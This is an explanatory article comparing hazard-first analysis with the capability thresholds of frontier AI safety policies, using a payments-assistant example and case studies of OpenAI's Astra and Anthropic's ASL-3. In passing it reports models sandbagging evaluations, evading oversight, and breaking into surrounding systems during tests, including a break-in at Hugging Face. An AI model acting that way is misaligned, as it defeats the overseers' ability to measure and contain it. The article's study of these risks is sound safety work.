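# Hazard lists and capability thresholds in deciding whether to deploy an AI system

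## The deployment decision and the two places to start

Deployment is when an AI system leaves development and people start to use it. Before then, somebody has to judge whether the system is safe enough, and they can start from the harms it might cause or from what it can do. In a hazard-first procedure, a team lists the concrete ways this particular system could hurt somebody, then looks for protection against each. In a capability-first procedure, a team measures what the underlying model can do, or uses a proxy such as the amount of computation that went into training it, then assigns the system to a class and applies the protection that goes with that class. Leading AI companies mostly write capability-first public safety policies. Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and chemical plants have several hazard-first methods, some decades old.

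### What the decision is and who takes it

A deployment decision determines whether, how and under what conditions people can use a system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the release of a bare model, an application or a service, and also to a developer's choice to let its own staff use a new model. Outsiders know much less about these internal decisions, although developers often use the most advanced systems internally first.

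A developer deciding whether to deploy an AI system can release it to everyone, restrict the release, add safeguards and then reassess, delay, or stop. A restricted release might be limited to vetted customers, to a group that grows slowly, or to people who use the model through the company's servers and cannot download it. Safeguards are any measures that lower the likelihood or severity of harm. Stopping after a launch means withdrawing or recalling the system.

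Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer may have to choose among these answers several times for the same model. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that finds the risk unacceptable holds back, restricts or recalls the model as necessary, adds safeguards, and repeats the assessment from the beginning. It can therefore reverse an earlier decision to deploy. Companies differ in how far they commit to the stricter answers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine include conditions for halting a deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

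The company that built the model usually decides whether to deploy it, and also writes the standard that the model has to meet. In aviation, by contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. Often another company buys access to an AI model and builds a product on it, and that company has to decide whether to deploy its own product. The European Commission's chapter addresses only the model's developer, though the developer should consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build the model into.

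Whoever decides whether to deploy a system may have to defend the decision to a regulator or a board. One way to do so is with a safety case, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

### An email and payments assistant, and the terms for judging it

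For example, a company might sell a consumer assistant that runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The user connects a mailbox and a bank account. The assistant reads incoming mail, writes and sends replies, and pays bills, sometimes without asking first. The company pays a separate developer for access to the model and supplies everything else: the app, the standing instructions, and the connections to the mail server and the bank.

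A **loss** is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one hazard-first method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) let those people decide which losses to list. The handbook's examples range from death and injury to leaked information and unhappy customers. For the assistant, the obvious losses are a thief getting the user's savings and a stranger reading private correspondence.

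A **hazard** is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions around it are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference between a hazard and a loss using a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is, which the plant's engineers can't control. They can control the release, so the release is the hazard. The assistant is in a hazardous state when it pays someone the user did not mean to pay. Whether the user loses their savings then depends on how much was in the account and whether the bank can reverse the transfer.

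Bengio and colleagues define a hazard more broadly, as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm", which would include a fraudulent invoice arriving in the inbox. The handbook's definition would exclude the invoice because it comes from outside and the company cannot stop criminals from writing emails. The narrower definition suits a deployment decision better because the designers can act on everything on the resulting list. From here on, "hazard" has this narrower meaning.

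**Risk** combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. An assistant that overpays the milkman by a few pence every month makes more errors than one that empties an account once in a million payments, so counting errors alone would wrongly rank it as the greater risk. **Residual risk** is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and releasing the system means accepting it.

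The European Commission's chapter separately lists three more terms for where risk comes from. **Capability** is the most a model can do. Testers have to try to draw it out, because a poor prompt or a missing tool can make a model look weaker than it is. **Propensity** is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. **Affordances** are the tools, permissions and access that a deployment gives it.

Suppose the assistant's model has the capability to pick out almost every forged invoice when a tester asks it to look for forgeries. In ordinary use, the same model may still pay a forged invoice because the covering email is polite and marked urgent, and if it often does this, that is a propensity. Payment access is an affordance, and without it neither the capability nor the propensity would put the savings in danger. The company can narrow that access with a spending cap or a rule that the user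 must approve each new payee. Moving the model to a plain chat window would remove the access entirely without changing the model's capabilities.

A **capability threshold** is a stated level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, sets one at the point where a model can meaningfully help novices (people with only a basic technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. Older industries more often limit the risk itself. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation criterion that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold includes no such probability. It uses ability as a proxy for risk, and the accuracy of that proxy depends on who has access to the model and what other obstacles they face.

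A **tier** is a class of systems subject to the same set of duties or safeguards. Capability thresholds can mark the boundaries between tiers, and so can cruder measures. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its most heavily regulated class if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

### The two procedures

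A capability-first decision runs roughly like this:

1. The developer tests what the model can do at its best, or looks up a proxy such as training compute.
2. It compares the result with thresholds that it, or a legislator, wrote beforehand. The comparison puts the model in a tier.
3. It reads off the safeguards that the tier requires.
4. It checks that those safeguards are in place and work, and then releases, restricts, delays or stops.

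A hazard-first decision takes another route:

1. The team asks the people with a stake in the system which losses they will not accept.
2. It lists the states of the system that could lead to those losses.
3. It works out how the system, including its users and the other software around it, could get into each of those states.
4. It chooses safeguards against each route, judges the residual risk, and then releases, restricts, delays or stops.

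The two procedures lead teams assessing the assistant to ask different questions in the first week. A capability-first team asks whether the model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network. If the model stays below the thresholds, the ordinary safeguards apply and the release can go ahead. A hazard-first team asks how money could reach the wrong person, and soon has to consider forged invoices, spending caps and the wording of the confirmation screen.

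The order of the two procedures matters when the result of the first decides whether the second happens, or how much effort goes into it. It would hardly matter if a company carried out both in full and compared the results. If a company reserves detailed hazard analysis for models above a capability threshold, and the assistant's model falls below it, nobody lists the hazards. The misdirected payment then goes unexamined, even if the capability tests were accurate. Similarly, a team that starts from the harms of email and payments, and tests only for abilities that bear on those harms, may never check whether a user could get help with a pathogen by asking the same assistant.

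The European Commission's chapter contains a filter of this sort. Developers run quick, often automated tests at set points in a model's life, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount. The results help them decide whether to broaden the assessment, deepen it, or begin a full one. Whatever the quick tests show, a full assessment is due before the model goes on the market. A company policy without that requirement would depend much more on its first step.

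### Where the approaches come from, and two meanings of "bottom-up"

The hazard-first method that matters most for this comparison is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which finds hazards by examining who controls what in a system and how that control can fail. It comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who set out its theory in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Leveson and Thomas trace the underlying ideas to the systems theory that developed after the Second World War and was first used in engineering for missile and early-warning systems in the 1950s and 1960s. The capability-first policies of AI companies date from 2023, when METR introduced the concept and the first company piloted such a policy that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of their own, and four more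 have since joined them. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, nine contain capability thresholds.

People often call the two approaches "bottom-up" and "top-down", which is likely to mislead readers who know safety engineering. In that field, a bottom-up analysis starts from parts. In failure mode and effects analysis, the standard example, the analyst breaks a machine into components, asks how each could fail, and follows the effects upwards. STPA starts with losses to the whole system, and Leveson and Thomas say its accident model copes with complex systems "because it works top-down rather than bottom up". In the slides *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation*, Leveson draws the same contrast between top-down system engineering and the practice of taking a system apart to make each component more reliable.

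The engineers' distinction matters because a system can cause a loss while every part works. Leveson and Thomas give an example from car ferries on the Washington state coast. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the device in the parked cars, and on arrival nobody could drive them off the deck. No component had failed, so a search for failing components would have found nothing. The assistant could go wrong in much the same way if a forged invoice passed through a mail reader and a payment tool that were both working correctly.

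When comparing hazard lists with capability thresholds, "bottom-up" means starting from concrete hazards and working up to a judgement about the system. "Top-down" means starting from a class of system and working down to the safeguards for one member of it. Engineers use these terms differently. They treat STPA as a model top-down method, but it counts as bottom-up here because it starts from hazards. The terms "hazard-first" and "capability-first" avoid this confusion.

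The two approaches overlap, because developers usually derive capability thresholds from a threat model, a described route by which a person or a model could cause a severe harm. Google DeepMind's policy, in the passage that METR quotes, starts with a short hazard analysis. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and only then defines the abilities a model would need to follow them. In the European Commission's chapter, developers likewise identify risks and write scenarios for them before they judge the model against tiers.

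So a capability-first team also has a list of hazards, but it differs from a hazard-first team's list in when it was written, for which system, and how severe a harm had to be to qualify. The most common threat models METR found concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some companies' policies are broader. Cohere's covers insecure code and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's takes account of the intended use. But a developer typically draws up its threat models for a whole line of models, before anyone plans to connect one of them to a mailbox and a bank account.

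## Setting a capability threshold

The case for starting from capability rests on three premises: people can cause severe harm with a model only if it has certain abilities, testers can measure those abilities before any harm occurs, and the risk of releasing a model that lacks them is acceptable by default.

Developers build these premises into their policies. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), each main threshold is the smallest set of abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm. A model that reaches none of the framework's thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to the harm scenarios that Google has worked out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for abilities that the company can measure with tests that closely track the potential harm.

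That default covers only the scenarios on Google's list, and Google leaves other risks to its wider safety practices. It also stops applying as models improve. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had placed its Astra model at its highest level for cyberattack ability.

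Starting from capability is also practical, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't know everything customers will build with it, and with a threshold it doesn't have to guess. It also reduces the work, since one assessment covers every product built on the model. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version only if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier reasoning.

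The other advantage is that a developer that commits in advance to a level and a response has less room to redefine "dangerous" once a product is ready to launch. The strength of that commitment depends on the wording. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI mostly doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

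Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but it has loosened that commitment. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

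### Choosing the domains

A developer first decides which kinds of ability deserve a threshold at all. OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal route from the ability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
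4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can undo it.

Three areas meet the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The payments assistant's main hazard would not. Tests could measure how often the assistant pays forged invoices, but the losses are unlikely to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and invoice fraud existed before frontier AI.

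Capability thresholds depend on measurement, so the "measurable" criterion excludes dangers that OpenAI can't yet measure rigorously. OpenAI puts these on a second list, of research categories, and works on better threat models and tests for them. The list includes nuclear and radiological threats and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Even a very serious danger may therefore lack a threshold because nobody knows how to test for it.

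Google covers four domains. Its domains for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are close to OpenAI's. The third, harmful manipulation, concerns models that can systematically change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings, and Google calls its work on this domain exploratory. The fourth combines AI research with misalignment, where a model acts on aims that its developer did not intend.

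Anthropic has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The misalignment threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for autonomy and subterfuge. A model could therefore cross this threshold without becoming more capable, because a company gave it more access.

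Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model's skill at them does not trigger anything under its policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI classed its model GPT-5.5 as High for cyber ability, added safeguards and opened a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network attack but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy.

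### Writing the threat model

For each domain, the developer writes a threat model. A usable threat model specifies the attacker, the target, the method, and the obstacles to the attack. The developer can then ask which of those obstacles the AI system might remove.

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it, and evading detection. Planning mostly takes information. Physical barriers and the screening of DNA orders hinder acquisition, while formulation depends on tacit laboratory skill, which people learn by practice. Language models mainly lower the information barriers.

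Breaking the route into stages also shows where measurement is weak. Most existing tests cover planning and parts of enhancement. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with formulation and delivery, where the potential consequences are greatest. A low score on the available tests is therefore good evidence about only some of the obstacles.

### Stating the level

The developer next has to decide how much capability is too much. OpenAI uses two levels. A model at **High** significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, for example by letting novices make a known pathogen. A model at **Critical** opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. Neither level depends on training compute. OpenAI covers legal compute thresholds separately, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

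Google also has two kinds of level, but they differ in how bad the harm would be. A model that reaches a **Critical Capability Level** may, without safeguards, create a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, of April 2026, added **Tracked Capability Levels** for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The other applies when a model understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

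All three developers have a threshold for models that could help people of modest skill or means cause mass harm with biological or chemical weapons. The phrases quoted below define each threshold.

| Developer and level | Who gets help | How much help | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021 | "create known biological or chemical threats" |
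| Google, Critical Capability Level | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios", compared with having no generative AI | cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help", with no comparison given | "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |

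OpenAI's wording comes closest to describing an experiment. A tester could give one group of novices the model and another group the tools available in 2021, then compare how far each group gets. The tester could not let either group finish a weapon, so they would have to use harmless substitute tasks, and they would still need to decide what counts as "meaningful".

Expected harm depends on what the model can do, how many people attempt an attack, and how many victims a successful attack would claim. Two analysts could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model meets Google's threshold. The advantage of Google's wording is that it refers directly to the harm people want to prevent, while OpenAI's refers to an ability used as a proxy for that harm.

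Anthropic's wording is the hardest of the three to test, and the company has more or less conceded this. Anterola and colleagues quote its April 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes. The threshold for novel weapons had a different fault at the time, because many existing models already passed it if it was read literally. Anthropic rewrote that threshold in May. A model now passes if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Testers can now at least compare the model with a human expert.

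The thresholds for AI research are more numerical. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. One of Anthropic's criteria is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, with automated research plausibly a major cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one year would then be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

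Such numbers are easier to check, but some become available late. A developer can't observe several months of faster progress until those months have passed, and by then the danger that the threshold was meant to help anticipate may have begun. For this reason, OpenAI labels its speed criterion a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. It revised its threshold again in July 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

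### Attaching safeguards

OpenAI requires security controls against theft of any model that reaches the High threshold. If the model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs protection against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI's own staff use it on a large scale. The requirements for the Critical threshold apply from development onwards. The 2025 document does not specify adequate safeguards for that threshold, and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some.

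OpenAI has since promised to revise the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, August 2026). In late September, it was still working out how to codify safety cases for training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

To protect against theft, Google recommends a security level for each Critical Capability Level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and level 4 for AI that can fully automate it. To protect against misuse, staff develop safeguards rather than choosing them from a fixed list. They test the safeguards and estimate the residual risk, and a governance body decides whether that risk is acceptable. Staff must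 also write a safety case for a Critical level, but not for a Tracked one.

Google weighs the drawbacks of stronger security as well as the danger when it picks a security level. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but judges that stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, partly because defenders could use AI too. Choosing the safeguards for a threshold therefore involves a trade-off that can't be resolved by test results alone.

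Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy attached a list of controls to each of several AI Safety Levels. The company now considers such lists too rigid for future models and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For known weapons, the developer should have a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include automated filters on conversations, access controls and rewards for people who find ways around the filters.

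In October 2024, Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that its most accurate tests change often and that a predefined test may miss an emerging risk. This is a fair point, but leaving the tests open takes away much of the value of committing early. If a developer chooses both the test and the standard of argument after it has seen the model, outsiders have little to hold it to. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge.

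### Deriving a threshold from tolerable harm

Anterola and colleagues argue that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. They propose deciding how much harm is tolerable and working back to the capability that would produce it. They take the idea from Koessler and colleagues (2024), who recommended expected harm as the common measure for misuse thresholds. Expected harm is an average that accounts for both how often harm occurs and how severe it is.

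In its simplest form the calculation is:

extra expected harm per year = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

Rearranging it gives the threshold:

largest acceptable rise = tolerable extra harm per year ÷ (attempts per year × harm per success)

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that attackers make 20 serious attempts a year on regional power grids, that each success does $5 billion of damage, and that society will tolerate $100 million a year of extra expected harm from a new model. The largest acceptable rise in the attackers' success rate is then $100 million ÷ (20 × $5 billion), which is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. If attackers now succeed 1% of the time, the model may raise that to at most 1.1%.

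However, nobody knows the number of attempts very well, so the next table varies it tenfold in each direction and keeps the other invented numbers fixed. The last column shows the extra harm from a model that raises the chance of success by 0.5 percentage points.

| Attempts per year | Largest acceptable rise | Extra harm per year from a 0.5-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 percentage point | $50 million |
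| 20 | 0.1 percentage points | $500 million |
| 200 | 0.01 percentage points | $5 billion |

If the estimated number of attempts is off by a factor of ten, the threshold is too. A model with the same test results is well within the limit in the top row and fifty times over it in the bottom row. Better testing of the model would not reduce this uncertainty, because it is about how many attempts criminals will make.

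The acceptable rise in the middle row would also be hard to measure. By ordinary statistical standards, telling a 1.1% success rate from a 1% rate would take roughly 160,000 simulated attacks with the model and as many without it. A developer would have to translate the rise into something easier to observe, such as completing a particular task, and that translation adds uncertainty.

Anterola and colleagues use a fuller version of the formula. For each type of attack, they calculate the harm with and without AI, then add up the differences. This accounts for AI increasing the number of attempts and the damage per success, as well as the chance of success. They then multiply the total by an exposure figure, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and can be more than 1 for a downloadable model. A threshold derived from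 harm therefore depends on how the model is released as well as on the model itself. If vetting cut exposure to a tenth, for example, the acceptable rise in the grid example would be ten times larger.

For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure from California's law on frontier AI. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access.

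These figures are rough, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They chose many of the inputs, including the exposure figures, by judgement, and they don't subtract the damage that AI helps defenders prevent. Their total also covers a year of mostly small crimes, while the California figure refers to damage from a single incident. Nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing and email fraud. Removing these attacks would still leave about $18 billion, so their finding against unrestricted public access holds even if the estimate is considerably too high. Their finding on vetted access, however, changes with the assumptions.

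The proposed cyber threshold is much simpler than the calculation. A model crosses it by completing, at least some of the time, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Testers would fix the software around the model, the number of trials, and a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) beforehand. They would fix the budget because models succeed more often with larger ones. No model from before 2026 had finished the whole attack. GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 trials, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

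Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter. But they use a Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero after a single success, however many trials there were, so one lucky run still decides. A required minimum of, say, 5% would avoid this, but they reject such a cut-off because somebody would have to defend the number.

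Anterola and colleagues write that the proposed line would stand even if the dollar figures in the harm calculation changed, because it marks the point at which models first complete the entire attack. So in their best-developed case, an observed jump in ability sets the threshold, and expected harm helps explain why the jump matters and how widely the model should be released.

For biological weapons, the chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage, so a model that doubled the chance of getting through planning and changed nothing else would double the chance of the whole attack succeeding. But they find the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold, and they don't estimate the number of attempts or the harm per attack. For automated AI research, they don't use expected harm, because faster research could worsen many different dangers and doesn't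 lead to any single one. They propose measuring AI progress, establishing its usual trend, and setting the threshold where a model breaks that trend.

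## Testing a model against a threshold and acting on the result

Once a threshold exists, the developer has to decide whether each new model crosses it. The developer can test only safer substitutes for the dangerous act, so people have to judge what the results imply about the act itself.

### How a developer places a model

OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on a new frontier model. For each test, the company has already chosen a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The committee can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as probing by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. In making its decision, it considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores. OpenAI's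 senior management can accept or reject the committee's recommendations.

The tests should find the most that an attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore uses the strongest settings, the best supporting software available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the company plans to make a model downloadable, testers may also need to train it further, as an attacker could. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model.

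A developer that does too little to draw out a model's abilities in testing will make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy's update log that some of its tests before October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought this was unlikely to have caused a large underestimate of the model's abilities. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI can't find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging, its framework allows it to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

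Models also improve between tests, through further training and better software, so a developer needs some margin below the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts better algorithms. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase, a model with a sixfold buffer at one test will still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5 at the next. But Anthropic hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish such a buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the number with informal estimates because the science of testing was not mature enough for anything more precise. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods.

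Even with a good test, it is much harder to show that a model is below a threshold than to fail to show that it is above. If a model fails all 20 of its attempts at a simulated attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% by ordinary statistical standards. To rule out a rate above 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row, and they would need to be confident that the model had performed as well as it could.

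A round of testing can show that a model is above a threshold, show that it is below, or be inconclusive, and a policy needs a rule for the inconclusive case. Under OpenAI's framework, the committee may conclude that a model is below a threshold if the model doesn't reach the scores chosen in advance. Anthropic's 2024 policy instead required staff to make a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold.

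### OpenAI's Astra, August and September 2026

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

The public events began on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After several days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra, except work that met the new requirements.

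On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run and much other work on Astra were still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

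OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it designated Astra Critical. It described two kinds of evidence. The first came from ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra had scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on the new version than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The second came from expert-led assessments, in which Astra broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer underneath, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

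These results are impressive, but the examples OpenAI published come from browser software and an operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and to flaws of every severity. OpenAI had to judge that the model could do the same in other systems. Expert judgement led to the more cautious classification in this case, but another developer could judge that similar results fall short of "many".

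On the day it designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra would be generally available, but only a small group of testers could at first use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI would later widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considered riskier would have more requests refused, and it warned all users that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work.

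OpenAI supported the decision with tests of the safeguards and of how the model tends to behave. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other protections would have to stop the rest. OpenAI also tested whether very hard tasks would lead the models to try to break into surrounding systems. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

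It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. In its defence, on 7 August it had found only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and by the time it formally designated Astra as Critical, it had also approved the safeguards. Astra was therefore never officially Critical without approved safeguards, but a developer that can choose when to make the designation can always ensure this. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and on 18 August it was still promising the update.

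### What the Astra threshold caused

The threshold probably had less effect on the pause than the timing suggests. OpenAI had already begun to restrict its research systems after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. In its September account, the company says that the two-week pause came after that incident and was meant to harden its training systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that earlier in the week of the 7 August announcement, OpenAI staff told a security conference that testing had slowed while the company improved its security. However, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident specifically, so its account is slightly inconsistent.

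The table gives OpenAI's stated or implied reason for each step and an estimate of what the company would have done without a threshold.

| Step | Reason | Likely without the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training | Hardening research systems after the incident | Yes |
| Hold on the largest run until 28 August | The incident and the evidence about Astra | Probably, perhaps for less time |
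| Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools | The finding of 7 August | Less likely so soon |
| Strictest security for work on Astra | The finding of 7 August | Partly, since all cyber-related work had to meet the same standard |
| Limited access to advanced cyber features | Astra's much greater cyber ability | Probably |

The estimate for limited access is based partly on Anthropic's release of a safer version of Mythos in June, even though the company's policy has no cyber threshold. A manager there told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Commercial caution, fear of a scandal and concern about attacks can all lead a company to restrict a model without a written threshold.

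The clearest effects of the threshold were the extra monitoring and the early announcement. OpenAI's framework calls for the company to publish test results around major deployments, and OpenAI disclosed its doubts about Astra more than three weeks before it designated the model. Because the level had a name and a published definition, the company had something definite to announce, and outsiders could check its conduct against the definition.

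### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, linked capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards. ASL-2 applied to the models available at the time. ASL-3 was stricter, and its deployment rules mainly concerned people with modest resources who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, planning to add detail as it learned more. The policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

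*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, describes an exception to that promise. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version broadened the exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in May 2025 is the best evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, believes that without something very like the policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for weapons development (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). A public goal made it easier to get help from busy people in many departments, some of whom had their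 own ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky has a stake in the policy, but he also doubts whether this particular goal deserved so much effort.

Anthropic activated the level without having shown that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model's passing a written test doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work with its help. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous (Anthropic, 2026). More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial finishes. The company calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity". Nine months after activation, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence of high risk.

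### February 2026 and version 3.0

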